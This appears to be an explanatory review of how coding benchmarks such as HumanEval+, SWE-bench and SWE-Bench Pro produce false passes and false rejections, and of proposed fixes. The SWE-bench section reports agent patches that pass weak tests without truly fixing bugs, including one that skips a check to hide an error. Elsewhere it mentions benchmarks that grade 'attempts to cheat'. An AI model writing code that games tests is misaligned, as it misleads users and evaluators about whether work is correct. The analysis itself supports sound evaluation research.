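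Most of the roughly 764 tests per problem in HumanEval+ were redundant. Liu and colleagues built a reduced version with 16.1 tests per problem, and it lowered GPT-4's score almost as far, to 78.0% compared with 76.2% for the full set. The most useful tests for the reduced set were those that had caught wrong programs from other models. A set chosen only to run every branch of the reference solution was much weaker, leaving GPT-4 at 86.0%. In the `common` problem, a single test runs every line of the wrong solution, but whether it catches the bug depends on its input numbers.

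### What the extra tests changed

The researchers tested 26 models, and almost every score fell. The table shows pass@1 for five of them, with one deterministic attempt per problem.

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2% | 64.6% |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3% | 67.1% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 51.8% | 42.7% |

GPT-4 solved 145 problems under the original tests but only 125 under the stricter ones, so the stricter tests showed about one in seven of its passing programs to be wrong. Liu and colleagues report relative drops of up to 19.3% for pass@1 and 28.9% for pass@100. A larger k gives a model more chances to produce a wrong program that passes the original tests.

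They also reported that two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, did no better than ChatGPT on HumanEval but overtook it on HumanEval+. The evidence for this change in ranking is fairly weak, and much weaker than the evidence that scores fell. WizardCoder-CodeLlama's lead is two problems out of 164. When the researchers drew 200 samples per problem, which gives a steadier estimate, WizardCoder-CodeLlama trailed ChatGPT on both versions and Phind-CodeLlama led on both.

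### Errors in HumanEval's reference solutions

A reference solution can be wrong. Liu and colleagues rewrote all of HumanEval's reference solutions and compared their versions with the originals. They found 18 defects, affecting 11% of the problems. Ten were logic errors, five were failures on edge cases such as an empty list, and three were solutions that ran slowly on reasonably sized inputs.

One of the logic errors is in problem 124, which asks whether a date is valid. For months with 30 days, the original reference solution has this check:

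```python
if month in [4, 6, 9, 11] and day < 1 or day > 30:
    return False
```

Python evaluates `and` before `or`, so the condition is true whenever `day` is over 30, whatever the month. The function therefore rejects 31 December 1999. Brackets around `day < 1 or day > 30` would fix it.

HumanEval's tests included no valid date on the 31st, so they didn't reveal the error. A model would pass whether it made the same mistake or wrote the function correctly.

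Adding tests without correcting the reference solution would have made correct programs fail, while programs with the bracket error still passed. EvalPlus gets its expected outputs by running the reference solution, so the expected output for the new input `12-31-1999` would have been `False`. Liu and colleagues therefore replaced the reference solutions before generating the expected outputs.

### AlphaCode's earlier estimates

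A year before EvalPlus, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) estimated false passes by hand in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*. They needed reliable tests for CodeContests, the dataset they were building for AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests. From each of several datasets, they randomly picked 50 problems for which one of their smaller models had written a passing solution, then read one such solution per problem.

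| Dataset | Tests per problem | Wrong solutions | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% | not measured |
| APPS | 21.0 | 60% | 70% |
| CodeContests, before improvements | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, after improvements | 203.7 | 4% | 46% |

To improve CodeContests, Li and colleagues mutated existing test inputs and ran 30 correct human solutions on each new input. They kept an input only if all 30 outputs matched. This is safer than relying on one reference solution, because 30 people are unlikely to make the same mistake, but most benchmarks don't have enough correct solutions to do it. They also dropped problems that still had fewer than five hidden or generated tests, and problems whose tests all expected the same output, since a program that always prints "YES" could pass those. So the fall from 62% to 4% comes partly from better tests and partly from removing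 badly tested problems.

The percentages are rough because each comes from only 50 solutions. The 4%, for example, is two wrong solutions, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 13%. The percentages also depend on the model and on how many attempts it had, which was up to 200 per problem on HumanEval, 10,000 on APPS and a million on CodeContests. The more attempts a weak model gets, the more likely it is to produce wrong code that the tests miss. This may partly explain why HumanEval's 30% is about twice the share that HumanEval+ later found for GPT-4 with one attempt.

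Slow solutions still made up about 42% of the sample after the improvements. The contest site Codeforces doesn't fully display tests longer than about 400 characters, so the dataset lacked the large inputs that would make a slow program exceed its time limit. Mutating a short input usually gives another short input, which probably explains why the extra tests did so little to catch slow solutions.

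For HumanEval, these findings from AlphaCode and EvalPlus are now of historical interest. Ye, Liu and colleagues report in *Themis* that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, an open model that can run on one graphics card, scores 88.4% on HumanEval, the same as GPT-4 in 2023, and 84.1% on HumanEval+. Researchers still use both versions for small models and controlled experiments. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) reports that EngGPT2 scored 45.2% on HumanEval with one attempt and 92.0% with eight. Jadhav and colleagues used HumanEval+ to measure how the wording of prompts affects code.

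### Weak tests in SWE-bench

SWE-bench has the same problem on a larger scale, because the developers wrote its tests to check their own fix, not to catch every wrong alternative.

SWE-bench misses some wrong patches because it runs only the test files that the developers' pull request changed. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran the projects' other tests on 877 patches from three agents, all of which had passed SWE-bench Verified. Of these patches, 68 (7.8%) failed a test of the program's behaviour that the developers' own patch passes. This gap is easy to close because the missing tests already exist.

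Other wrong patches pass because no test uses an input that exposes the error. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the plotting library seaborn, whose `PolyFit` function fits a curve to pairs of x and y values and must handle missing data. An IBM agent wrote a patch that removes missing values from x and y separately and raises an error if the two lists then differ in length. The patch passes the original test, which has missing values in both x and y, but fails an added test in which only x has missing values.

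A patch can also remove the symptom without fixing the cause. In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, creating an ordinary point with evaluation switched off raised an error about imaginary coordinates, because the check for imaginary numbers returned an unevaluated expression that Python treated as true. The developers fixed the check, while the agent CodeStory skipped it whenever evaluation was off. This stopped the false error but also allowed points that do have imaginary coordinates. SWE-bench accepted CodeStory's patch, and Wang and colleagues exposed the flaw by trying to create such a point.

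### How many accepted patches are wrong

Estimates vary widely, mainly because researchers have used different standards for what counts as wrong.

| Study | Accepted patches examined | Method | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleithan and colleagues, 2024 | 251, from one agent | comparison with the developers' patches by hand | 31% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | 877, from three agents | all developer tests, generated tests, inspection of a sample | about 11% |
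| Yu and colleagues (UTBoost), 2025 | those of 45 agents on SWE-bench Verified | generated tests reviewed by hand, corrected log parser | 169 patches |
| Yu and colleagues (SWE-ABS), 2026 | 11,041, from 30 agents | tests generated and filtered by language models | 20% |

The 31% comes from Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-Bench+*. Three of the researchers compared each patch with the developers' patch and judged 32 incorrect, 37 incomplete and nine to have changed the wrong files or functions. This figure may be too high, because correct patches can differ from the developers'. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, cite a study in which 45 of 177 correct patches had different code from the developers' version, some of them in a different place. One of Aleithan and colleagues' examples also looks doubtful. They call a patch incorrect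 because it reverses a dictionary's keys, while the developers' patch reverses the whole dictionary. In Python, reversing a dictionary goes through its keys in reverse order, so by that description the two patches should behave the same.

Wang and colleagues gave a language model the agent's patch and the developers' patch, and asked it to write tests that pass with one and fail with the other. It succeeded for 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%. The researchers inspected 77 of those 260 patches and found that 22 were certainly wrong and 4 were correct, but they couldn't decide on the other 51.

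If the same share of all 260 is wrong, about 11% of the accepted patches are wrong, counting those caught only by the developers' other tests. That would inflate the agents' scores by about six percentage points. If all the undecided patches were also wrong, the share would be about 31%. So most of the uncertainty comes from issues that are unclear about what the program should do.

UTBoost's count of wrong patches is probably too low, because its GPT-4o-based generator found better tests for only 26 of the 500 tasks. On those 26 tasks, 92 of the 584 accepted patches were wrong. Two of the researchers checked the disagreements by hand. The researchers found many of the other wrong patches by repairing SWE-bench's log parser, which sometimes mistook a line of description for a test name.

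Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, strengthened the tests for about half of the tasks. They first had a language model write tests for code that was near the developers' changes but that the existing tests didn't run. A model then wrote wrong patches that passed the original tests, and they added tests to reject any that also passed the new ones. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 previously accepted patches.

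Some of those rejections are debatable. In one Django task, the patch has to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which must be a string. The developers' patch converts the password with `str()`, and 25 agents' patches don't. A new test uses a password that isn't a string, so all 25 fail. But the issue, as the researchers summarise it, only calls for a different function and doesn't mention such passwords. The researchers tried to avoid tests tied to the developers' patch, and three language models voted on whether each deliberately altered patch was different. Still, Wang and colleagues couldn't decide on two thirds of the differences they inspected, so the 20% probably includes some acceptable patches, and it may also leave out wrong ones that the new tests don't catch.

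### Whether rankings survive

Benchmarks mostly serve to compare models, and false passes matter less for that if they raise every score by about the same amount.

UTBoost's results mostly support this. On SWE-bench Verified, 34 of 45 agents kept their rank after the corrections. The top two agents fell from 55.0% and 54.2% to a tie at 53.6%. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of 300 tasks, 18 of 44 agents changed rank, but none moved more than three places.

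SWE-ABS changed the order more. The top agent lost 21% of its accepted patches, falling from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. The runner-up lost 16%, falling from 77.4% to 65.4%, and took the lead. But the original ranking of these two agents was not reliable, because they were only 1.4 points apart and, with 500 tasks, chance alone gives a score near 78% a standard error of almost two points.

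So stronger tests are unlikely to reverse a gap of 20 points, but they can easily reverse the one or two points that often separate leading models. They matter more for claims about how good a model is than for rankings. A score of 78.8% suggests that the benchmark is nearly solved, while 62.2% doesn't. A harder benchmark doesn't necessarily avoid the problem, since SWE-ABS found better tests for a similar share of tasks in a sample from SWE-Bench Pro.

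### Generating tests automatically

EvalPlus mutates existing inputs, which works well for short lists and strings but less well for contest problems, where inputs must follow detailed rules. Themis, by Ye and colleagues, has a language model write a program that generates the inputs. One problem has a row of up to 50 boxes, each holding 1 to 50 candies of one of three colours. The model first writes a validator that checks these limits, then a generator that produces typical cases, edge cases such as a single box, and more demanding cases. The validator discards illegal inputs, and the reference solution supplies the expected outputs.

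When DeepSeek-R1 wrote the test generators, the tests caught 95.6% of a set of wrong solutions, compared with 89.3% for the dataset's original tests and 66.2% for tests made by the EvalPlus method. Language models wrote these wrong solutions, so the rates may not hold for mistakes made by other models or by people. A generator can also produce inputs at the maximum allowed size, which helps catch slow solutions.

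Themis still depends on the reference solution, so an error like the one in problem 124 would carry over to its tests. Tests can also copy a bug from the program they are meant to check. To prevent this, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, hid the program from the model writing the tests.

Haeri and Ghelichi studied tests whose expected outputs come from a written specification instead. One model wrote a function from a short request, such as a parser that turns "2-5" into the list from 2 to 5. A second model wrote tests, and the first used the failures to repair its code. In one condition, the second model saw only the request and an instruction to cover invalid inputs and edge cases. In the other, it also saw a list of rules, such as what to do with a malformed range like "1-2-3". The researchers judged the final code using a separate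 set of handwritten tests that none of the models saw.

The rules raised the share of correct programs by 38 percentage points and cut the false rejection rate from 33% to zero. Without the rules, doubling the number of tests barely helped. The tester still caught 27 of 30 bugs when given the same rules as a plain paragraph, but only two when asked to plan its tests without them.

Part of this gain is unsurprising, because the rules contain answers that a tester with only the request has to guess. The rules made no difference on tasks where the algorithm was the hard part. Tests based on a specification avoid copying a reference solution's mistakes, but they copy any in the specification, which someone has to write first.

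Current models vary widely in how well they write tests. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) measured this on 17 tasks from finite element analysis, a method for simulating physical structures by dividing them into small pieces. A test succeeded only if it accepted the reference solution and rejected every program in a set of faulty ones. GPT-6 Astra's tests succeeded 82.6% of the time and Claude Fable 5.1's 49.9%, even though Claude Fable 5.1 was slightly better at writing the functions (87.1% against 82.4%).

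## Correct code that fails

False rejections often come from tests that developers wrote to confirm that a single bug fix works. A test added in the same pull request as the fix can call the fix's helper functions by name and require whatever output the new code gives. SWE-bench and SWE-Bench Pro reuse such tests. OpenAI points out that maintainers and contributors often work out the details in long discussions, so the problem description may not match what the tests check.

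### Unstated details and unstated behaviour

One SWE-bench Verified task comes from pylint, a linter for Python. The issue asks pylint's diagram tool to read type hints, so that a parameter written as `a: str = None` appears in the diagram with its type. The developers' fix added a helper function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, and the hidden tests import it. In shortened form, the import is:

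```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation
```

If a patch implements the same behavior under another name, this line raises an import error and Python runs none of the tests in the file, so the patch fails even if its diagrams are correct.

The unstated detail can also be an internal value. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes a Django task in which the username field of a login form must render the HTML attribute `maxlength` again. The test inspects the form object and requires the integer 255. Some patches failed because they stored the string `'255'`, as Django does elsewhere, even though they produced the same HTML as the reference solution.

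Other tests require behaviour that the prompt doesn't mention. In one SymPy task, the model must fix `nthroot_mod`, a function that solves equations of the form xⁿ = a mod p but misses the root x = 0 when a is divisible by p. The developers' pull request resolved this issue and two others about the same function, and its tests cover all three, but the prompt includes only this one. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described problem correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

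OpenAI first called tests for unstated details "narrow" and tests for unstated behaviour "wide". It later renamed the second problem "underspecified prompts", which places the fault in the prompt, though changing either the prompt or the test could remove the mismatch.

A patch sometimes fails because it follows the prompt. Another pylint issue is a request for the program to store its data according to a standard that, as described in the issue, uses a folder under `~/.local/share`. The developers chose the cache directory instead, and the test requires that location. None of the 30 best submissions to the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard solved this task.

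A test may still fairly check things the prompt leaves out. If the issue is that `round_half(2.5)` gives the wrong answer, a developer should expect a test of −2.5 as well. To tell fair tests from unfair ones, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) suggests giving the prompt to five competent developers who haven't seen the tests. Aggarwal and Hu ask whether every correct fix that such developers might reasonably write would pass. This standard is strict because a test that rejects even one plausible alternative is unfair, even if most developers would choose the behavior it requires.

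### Why the 59.4% applies only to hard tasks

In its February 2026 audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks, OpenAI found narrow tests in 35.5%, wide tests in 18.8% and miscellaneous faults in 5.1%, which add up to the 59.4% given earlier. OpenAI says in its summary that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks have tests that reject correct solutions. The breakdown clearly supports only about 54%, because it doesn't explain the miscellaneous faults.

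These shares don't extend to the other 362 tasks, because OpenAI chose tasks that its o3 model often failed. To estimate the rate for the whole benchmark, Aggarwal and Hu had two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each task's prompt and tests but not its reference solution. The models listed what the tests require, marked the requirements that the prompt leaves open, and described a reasonable fix that would violate each of those. A task counted as overspecified only if both models judged that some reasonable fix would fail the tests.

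On held-out validation tasks, the pair flagged 89% of those that earlier human audits had identified as overspecified and 4% of those that both annotators and agents had treated as fine. In SWE-bench Verified, they flagged 117 of the 500 tasks (23%), including 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 submissions solved and 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of those submissions solved.

Flagged tasks also tend to be harder, but that explains only part of the difference in results:

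| Annotators' estimate of time to fix | Tasks flagged | Average solve rate, flagged | Average solve rate, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 15 minutes | 13% | 41% | 93% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 25% | 32% | 85% |
| over 1 hour | 58% | 16% | 68% |

Applying the earlier correction for a checker's error rates barely changes the 23%. But the validation tasks were clear cases, and the judges may do worse on borderline ones.

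### Regrading failed patches

A low solve rate doesn't prove that the failed patches were correct, so Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the flagged tests and then regraded 2,186 failed patches from the top 30 submissions. Each patch had failed tests for the fix without breaking any old behaviour. A loosened test counted only if the reference solution passed it, the unfixed code failed it, and patches that had succeeded before still did. Of the failed patches, 61% passed the loosened tests.

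Weakening any test makes it easier to pass, so Aggarwal and Hu also forced the model to loosen tests on 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged. On these tasks, 29% of the patches that had failed the original tests passed the loosened ones. Most of these patches came from five tasks. In four of those tasks, the patches that the researchers read fixed the reported case but missed a related one. Some of the 61% are probably wrong in the same way.

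If every patch that passed the loosened tests on flagged tasks were correct, each submission would gain at most 33 to 60 of the 500 tasks, with a median of 45. The model that loosened the tests was also one of the two judges, so the experiment isn't independent of the flags. But the control adds only two to six tasks per submission, so weaker tests alone probably don't explain most of the gain.

False passes push scores the other way. The stricter tests in SWE-ABS lowered the scores of the top 30 submissions by about 15 percentage points on average, while the median gain here is 9 points. A total score can therefore be roughly right even if the verdicts on many individual tasks are wrong.

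### SWE-Bench Pro

Each task in SWE-Bench Pro has a written list of requirements and descriptions of new functions, which should make unstated requirements less common. OpenAI nevertheless estimated in July 2026 that about 30% of its 731 public tasks were broken, with faults of four main types:

- **Overly strict tests** enforce implementation details that the prompt doesn't specify.
- **Underspecified prompts** omit requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that a solver couldn't reasonably infer.
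- **Low-coverage tests** let incomplete fixes pass.
- **Misleading prompts** point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark, five months after making it.

Low-coverage tests let incorrect code pass, so the share of tasks that can fail correct code is lower than 30%. Excluding tasks whose main fault was low coverage, it is about 23% in the agent-assisted review and 25% in the engineers' review. An independent audit of the whole public set put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%, counting ambiguous prompts and tests that are too narrow. The figures are close, considering that the reviewers had to judge what a solver could infer.

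Aggarwal and Hu flagged a larger share of the benchmark, 35%. Their standard is stricter because a task with an unfair test can still be solved by someone who happens to make the expected choice. Their judges also missed more of the known cases on SWE-Bench Pro than on SWE-bench, and nobody has measured how often the judges wrongly flag SWE-Bench Pro tasks. The audit in *SWEPatchTest* (2026) excluded 37% of the tasks, but its quality score also penalised weak assertions and tests unrelated to the issue.

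Models had already reached 80.3% on this benchmark. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must pass at least a third of the broken ones. Low-coverage tests explain some of these passes. In other cases, the model may guess the expected detail, infer it from the surrounding code or remember the original fix.

### Searching tests for unstated names

*What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) measured the problem with a static audit of test code in five programming languages. The audit lists the names, file paths and literal values (such as exact error messages) that each scored test depends on, and classifies each one. For the pylint import above, such an audit would find the module `pylint.pyreverse.utils` in the existing code, but would not find `get_annotation` in the code or the prompt.

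On held-out data, the audit had a precision of 89.2% and a recall of 92.9%. Ding applied it to SWE-Milestone, a benchmark with 98 graded milestones and 35 published agent runs. In 25 of the milestones, at least one test depended on a name or path that the description didn't state and an agent couldn't infer.

With these dependencies, one missing name often stops a whole group of tests from compiling. Build units (parts of a program that compile together) with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, versus 48.4% for comparable units without one. The affected units might also be harder in other ways, so Ding withheld a single hidden name from the reference solution, which is known to be correct. In 126 of 128 cases, the unit's tests no longer compiled.

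Across four other benchmarks, the problem affected at least a third of tasks where the descriptions were release notes or summaries by language models, but almost none where people had screened the tasks or written them for their tests. Those tasks may still have unstated requirements. A search for missing names and paths would probably find nothing wrong with the SymPy task, because its prompt names `nthroot_mod`.

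Some tests in SWE-Milestone favoured agents that reproduced the original project's names. Removing those tests barely changed the ranking of agents, although it shifted scores within individual projects.

Like false passes, the faulty tests mostly reorder agents whose scores are close. Aggarwal and Hu find that counting the regraded patches as correct would change the rank of 28 of the top 30 submissions. But only 43 tasks separate the first of these submissions from the last, so small differences in how many patches pass can move a submission several places. After the change, the top three would be within two tasks of each other. The last submission would stay last, and another would rise from joint 23rd to joint 14th.

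### Rewriting the prompt

The most direct remedy is to add the missing requirement to the prompt. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) does this for the public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. Its prompts must state any behaviour that the reference patch adds and a hidden test checks, but not how the patch implements it.

In a task from the security scanner vuls, the prompt told agents to fall back on a directory's name. Two setups followed this instruction and reported `Sample.app`, but the test expected `Sample` because the reference patch removes the `.app` ending. The repaired prompt states that the ending is removed. To check their repairs, the researchers had a second engineer write a solution from the new text without having seen the original task or the reference patch. They kept the edit only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This shows that an engineer can pass the tests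 from the text alone, although another might still read it differently.

Dan and colleagues repaired 119 tasks with unstated requirements and discarded 22. They discarded a task if its test checked incidental details of the reference patch, because stating those details in the prompt would give away the solution. They also found other faults, many of them in the grading scripts, and in total repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks.

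Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the new version, so the tests for at most about four tasks could have rejected a correct patch from that model. The score is weaker evidence of whether the tests catch wrong patches. The new version also no longer separates the strongest models well, and the researchers offer a subset of 51 harder tasks for comparing them.

Rewritten prompts can also make a task too easy. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) gives the example of a SWE-Bench Pro task to add a function that detects the system's locale. The hidden tests import the function, so a solver needs to know its name, file and arguments. A fuller hint, written by a language model that had seen the reference patch, is thirteen times as long and also gives away part of the solution by specifying the shell command to run, the locales to prefer and the exception to raise.

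The researchers propose disclosing only the new names that are defined in the code and used in the tests, or the reverse. On 131 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, this gave 1.2 names per task, compared with 17.2 under a selection modelled on SWE-Bench Pro's own. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 91 of the tasks with the short lists and 92 to 95 with three kinds of longer list. Each task had only one run per setting, so a difference that small could be chance. The method wouldn't have helped with the vuls task, where the missing information was a behaviour.

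### Changing the tests

Benchmark authors could change the test instead of the prompt. For the Django form, Aggarwal and Hu replaced the check for the integer 255 with a check that the finished HTML contains `maxlength="255"`. The new check accepts both correct versions and still rejects a form without the attribute.

Loosening a test can let wrong code through. For the pylint storage task, the new test accepts almost any full path that contains the program's name. All 30 regraded patches passed, including one that used exactly the location named in the issue. But the test would also accept `/tmp/pylint`, which the issue gives no reason to use.

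Strengthening tests can make them reject correct code. Wu and colleagues report that an inspection of all 500 SWE-ABS tasks found new tests tied to the reference patch in 53 of them. Those tests were revised or removed before the main evaluation.

*Position* (2026) recommends replacing tests derived from one reference solution with checks that accept differently structured solutions, such as property-based tests or comparisons with alternative implementations. These checks work best if all valid solutions have a common entry point, such as a command or a web page. If a task asks for a new internal function without specifying its name, a fixed test can't reliably call it.

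Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* deals with this by writing some of the tests after the model has submitted its solution. Experts prepare a recipe for each task, and a validation agent uses it to write behavioural tests that fit the submitted code. For a task about adding Google Books as a source of book data, a recipe could require that a search with two matching books imports neither, and the validation agent would find the function that handles the search, whatever its name. The prompts can then be much shorter. The SWE-Bench Pro prompt for this task has 6,008 characters and mentions about 39 code symbols, while Snorkel AI's realistic version has 639 characters and mentions none.

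Adaptive tests remove the need to guess names, but they make scores harder to compare because submissions are no longer run against the same tests. One submission may fail because its tests were stricter. The validation agent also reads the submitted code, so its tests may copy the code's bugs. A recipe that fixes the expected behaviour in advance should reduce this risk. It would help to run the validation agent several times on known-good and known-bad solutions and publish how often its verdicts change.

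Snorkel AI also tests some codebase conventions that its prompts deliberately leave out, because a senior engineer would follow them without being told. Its leaderboard doesn't show how many correct solutions the adaptive tests reject. The best listed model scores 24.0%, but to count toward that score, a solution must get good marks for code quality as well as pass the tests.

### Writing tasks for evaluation

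After its second audit, OpenAI called for benchmarks that experienced developers build specifically to test models. These developers can write the prompt and the tests together, and check that the tests accept more than one solution.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) presents 100 tasks of this kind, each with a change request written by a practising engineer. Nearly half come with extra patches that the grader must classify correctly, including alternative solutions, lazy attempts and attempts to cheat. The alternative solutions are especially useful here because the requests leave many choices open. The median request has only 148 words, while the median reference solution changes 471 lines. The other tasks lack these patches, so there is less evidence that their graders accept different approaches.

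Another precaution is to keep the people who write the tests from seeing the reference solution. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), the test and reference authors work in separate workspaces from a shared specification. If the reference then fails a test, they have found a disagreement about what the specification means.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) instead checks each specification against tests that already exist. Three models from different families must agree that the specification describes all the public behaviour a competent engineer needs to know to pass the tests, without dictating the internals. The paper acknowledges that the writers and reviewers of the specifications saw the hidden tests. Because they knew what the tests required, they may have found a vague sentence clearer than a solver would. The blind re-implementation in SWE-Bench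 Pro V2 avoids this problem.

ProgramBench, released by Meta in May 2026, relies less on the written specification. The agent gets a compiled program that it can run but not read, along with the documentation, and has to write new code that behaves the same way. If it is unsure what should happen for some input, it can run the program to find out. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, a revised set of 50 such tasks, keeps a test only if the original program passes and a dummy program fails. These tasks leave little room for unstated behaviour, but they measure how well agents copy an existing program, which is only one part of software development.

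Purpose-built benchmarks tend to be small because each task takes a lot of work. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, but Pigott found that the difference was not statistically significant.

### Publishing an audit trail

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes a rule for all benchmarks, repaired or not: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each published score would come with an account of how the benchmark was reviewed and what was removed, which unstated interface details its tests require, what its makers did to limit leakage, and how much uncertainty remains. If the benchmark has a cleaner subset, the leaderboard would also report a score for that subset.

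The rule would also cover companies' internal benchmarks. Ganhotra's example is OpenAI's GPT-5.5 announcement, which reported a score of 73.1% on an internal benchmark without disclosing what the benchmark contains. He also notes that OpenAI published the results of its two audits but not its labels for individual tasks, so outsiders can't recalculate a model's score excluding the faulty tasks.

An audit trail is much cheaper than rebuilding a benchmark, though it doesn't make unfair tests fair. Aggarwal and Hu spent $94 to have both judges rate all their tasks, while engineers worked 404 hours to review flagged tasks for SWE-Bench Pro V2. Reporting a second score on only the unflagged tasks would show whether a model's lead depends on disputed tests. But a developer could pick the audit that removes the most of its model's failures, so the benchmark's maintainers should decide which tasks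 to exclude before anyone submits results.

Publishing the details that hidden tests require also makes them available for training, so a model could pass the unfair tests because it had been trained on them. Pigott limits this exposure by releasing 24 of the 100 tasks in full and holding back the other 76, so outsiders can inspect only about a quarter of the graders.

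## Testing constraints the prompt leaves out

The unstated requirements in SWE-bench are accidental, but some researchers leave requirements out on purpose, because people who ask for code rarely spell out everything they want and a good programmer fills in much of the rest. In *DevIntent*, Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026) built a small benchmark of this kind from 49 HumanEval+ problems.

Each problem has a complete "gold" prompt and an ambiguous prompt made by deleting some of the gold prompt's requirements. One stated test checks the requirements that remain in the ambiguous prompt, and up to three hidden tests check the deleted ones. The model never receives the gold prompt.

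### The intent violation rate

The benchmark's measure is the intent violation rate (IVR). For one problem, it is

$$\text{IVR} = \frac{\text{solutions that pass the stated test but fail a hidden test}}{\text{solutions that pass the stated test}}$$

Solutions that fail the stated test don't count. The overall rate is the average over all problems with at least one solution that passed the stated test.

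Problem 34 of HumanEval originally asks for the sorted unique elements of a list. The ambiguous prompt is "Return the unique elements in a list." The tests are:

```python
assert solution([-2, 4, 4, 6, 6]) == [-2, 4, 6]             # stated
assert solution([-2, 0, 5, 3, 5, 0, 3]) == [-2, 0, 3, 5]    # hidden
```

A programmer could reasonably answer the ambiguous prompt in at least three ways:

| Solution | Stated test | Hidden test |
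|---|---|---|
| `sorted(set(xs))` | passes | passes |
| `list(dict.fromkeys(xs))`, which keeps the order of first appearance | passes | fails, returning `[-2, 0, 5, 3]` |
| `list(set(xs))`, which returns the elements in Python's internal order | fails, returning `[4, -2, 6]` | not counted |

All five solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed the stated test and failed the hidden one, so its rate on this problem is 5/5, or 1. Three of GPT-4.1's five solutions passed the stated test, and all three failed the hidden one, so its rate is 3/3, also 1.

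### What the two models did

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions that passed the stated test | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Intent violation rate | 54.5% | 63.5% |
| 95% confidence interval | 40.4% to 68.1% | 50.0% to 76.5% |
| Problems counted | 47 | 46 |
| Problems with a rate of exactly 0 or 1 | 45 | 42 |

Haing and colleagues note that the intervals overlap, so the benchmark doesn't show which model is better. They also argue that the violations are systematic, since the rates cluster at 0 and 1 and random mistakes would produce more rates in between.

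However, the rates would cluster at 0 and 1 even if the models had done nothing wrong. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) repeatedly sampled programs for deliberately underspecified versions of HumanEval+ tasks. For about 90% of the tasks, all five programs from a model behaved identically on the benchmark's test inputs. Five programs that behave identically always give a rate of 0 or 1, whatever the hidden tests check. The clustering therefore shows that models behave consistently across samples, but not that their behaviour is wrong.

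The result depends almost entirely on the problem rather than the model. Of the 45 problems that count for both models, 25 have a rate of 1 for both and 15 have a rate of 0 for both.

Problem 25, which asks for the prime factors of a number, helps explain this. The hidden requirement is again ascending order, and all ten solutions met it because the usual method tries small divisors first and so finds the factors in order. The usual methods for problem 34 don't sort. The models may not have considered the developer's wishes in either case.

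### The leakage audit

Haing and colleagues validated their tests in two steps. The first was a leakage audit, which checked whether a solver could pass the stated test from the ambiguous prompt alone. Nine of the 49 problems failed. Some tests had type errors or required an output format that the prompt didn't mention, such as a list instead of a tuple. Others had hidden-constraint leakage, where the stated test also checked a requirement that was supposed to stay hidden.

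In the second step, they ran the HumanEval+ reference solution on every test and found faults in two more problems. One test had the wrong expected median. Another contained a contradictory requirement about counting an empty substring. The right answer for that case was also unclear in the mutation tests described earlier. The researchers corrected all 11 problems, and the reference solutions then passed every test.

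Hidden-constraint leakage usually makes the violation rate too low. Suppose the stated test for problem 34 had been `solution([3, 1, 1]) == [1, 3]`, and a model wrote ten solutions, eight that keep the original order and two that sort.

| Stated test | Solutions that pass it | Of those, fail the hidden test | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ignores order | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| requires sorted output | 2 | 0 | 0% |

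The leaking test removes exactly the solutions that the rate should count. If all ten solutions kept the original order, none would pass the stated test, and the problem would drop out of the average instead of contributing a rate of 100%. A model that can see the test might also infer from it that it should sort.

The real stated test for problem 34 still has a mild form of this fault. The ambiguous prompt doesn't specify an order, so `list(set(xs))` is a valid solution, but the test rejects it. GPT-4.1's two failures may well have been solutions of this kind. The leakage audit missed the fault because it checks only whether some solution written from the prompt alone can pass, and one using `dict.fromkeys` can. Running several different valid solutions against the test would have caught it.

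The paper is inconsistent about whether the models saw the stated test. Its text says they did, but the prompt template in its appendix contains only the task. GPT-4.1's failures on such a simple example are easier to explain if it saw only the task.

The same kind of fault may explain why none of the ten solutions to problem 112 passed the stated test, though the task could also be too hard for these models. The excluded problems barely affect the overall result. Scoring them all as 0 or all as 1 would put Claude's rate between 52% and 56% and GPT-4.1's between 60% and 66%.

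### What a reader could infer

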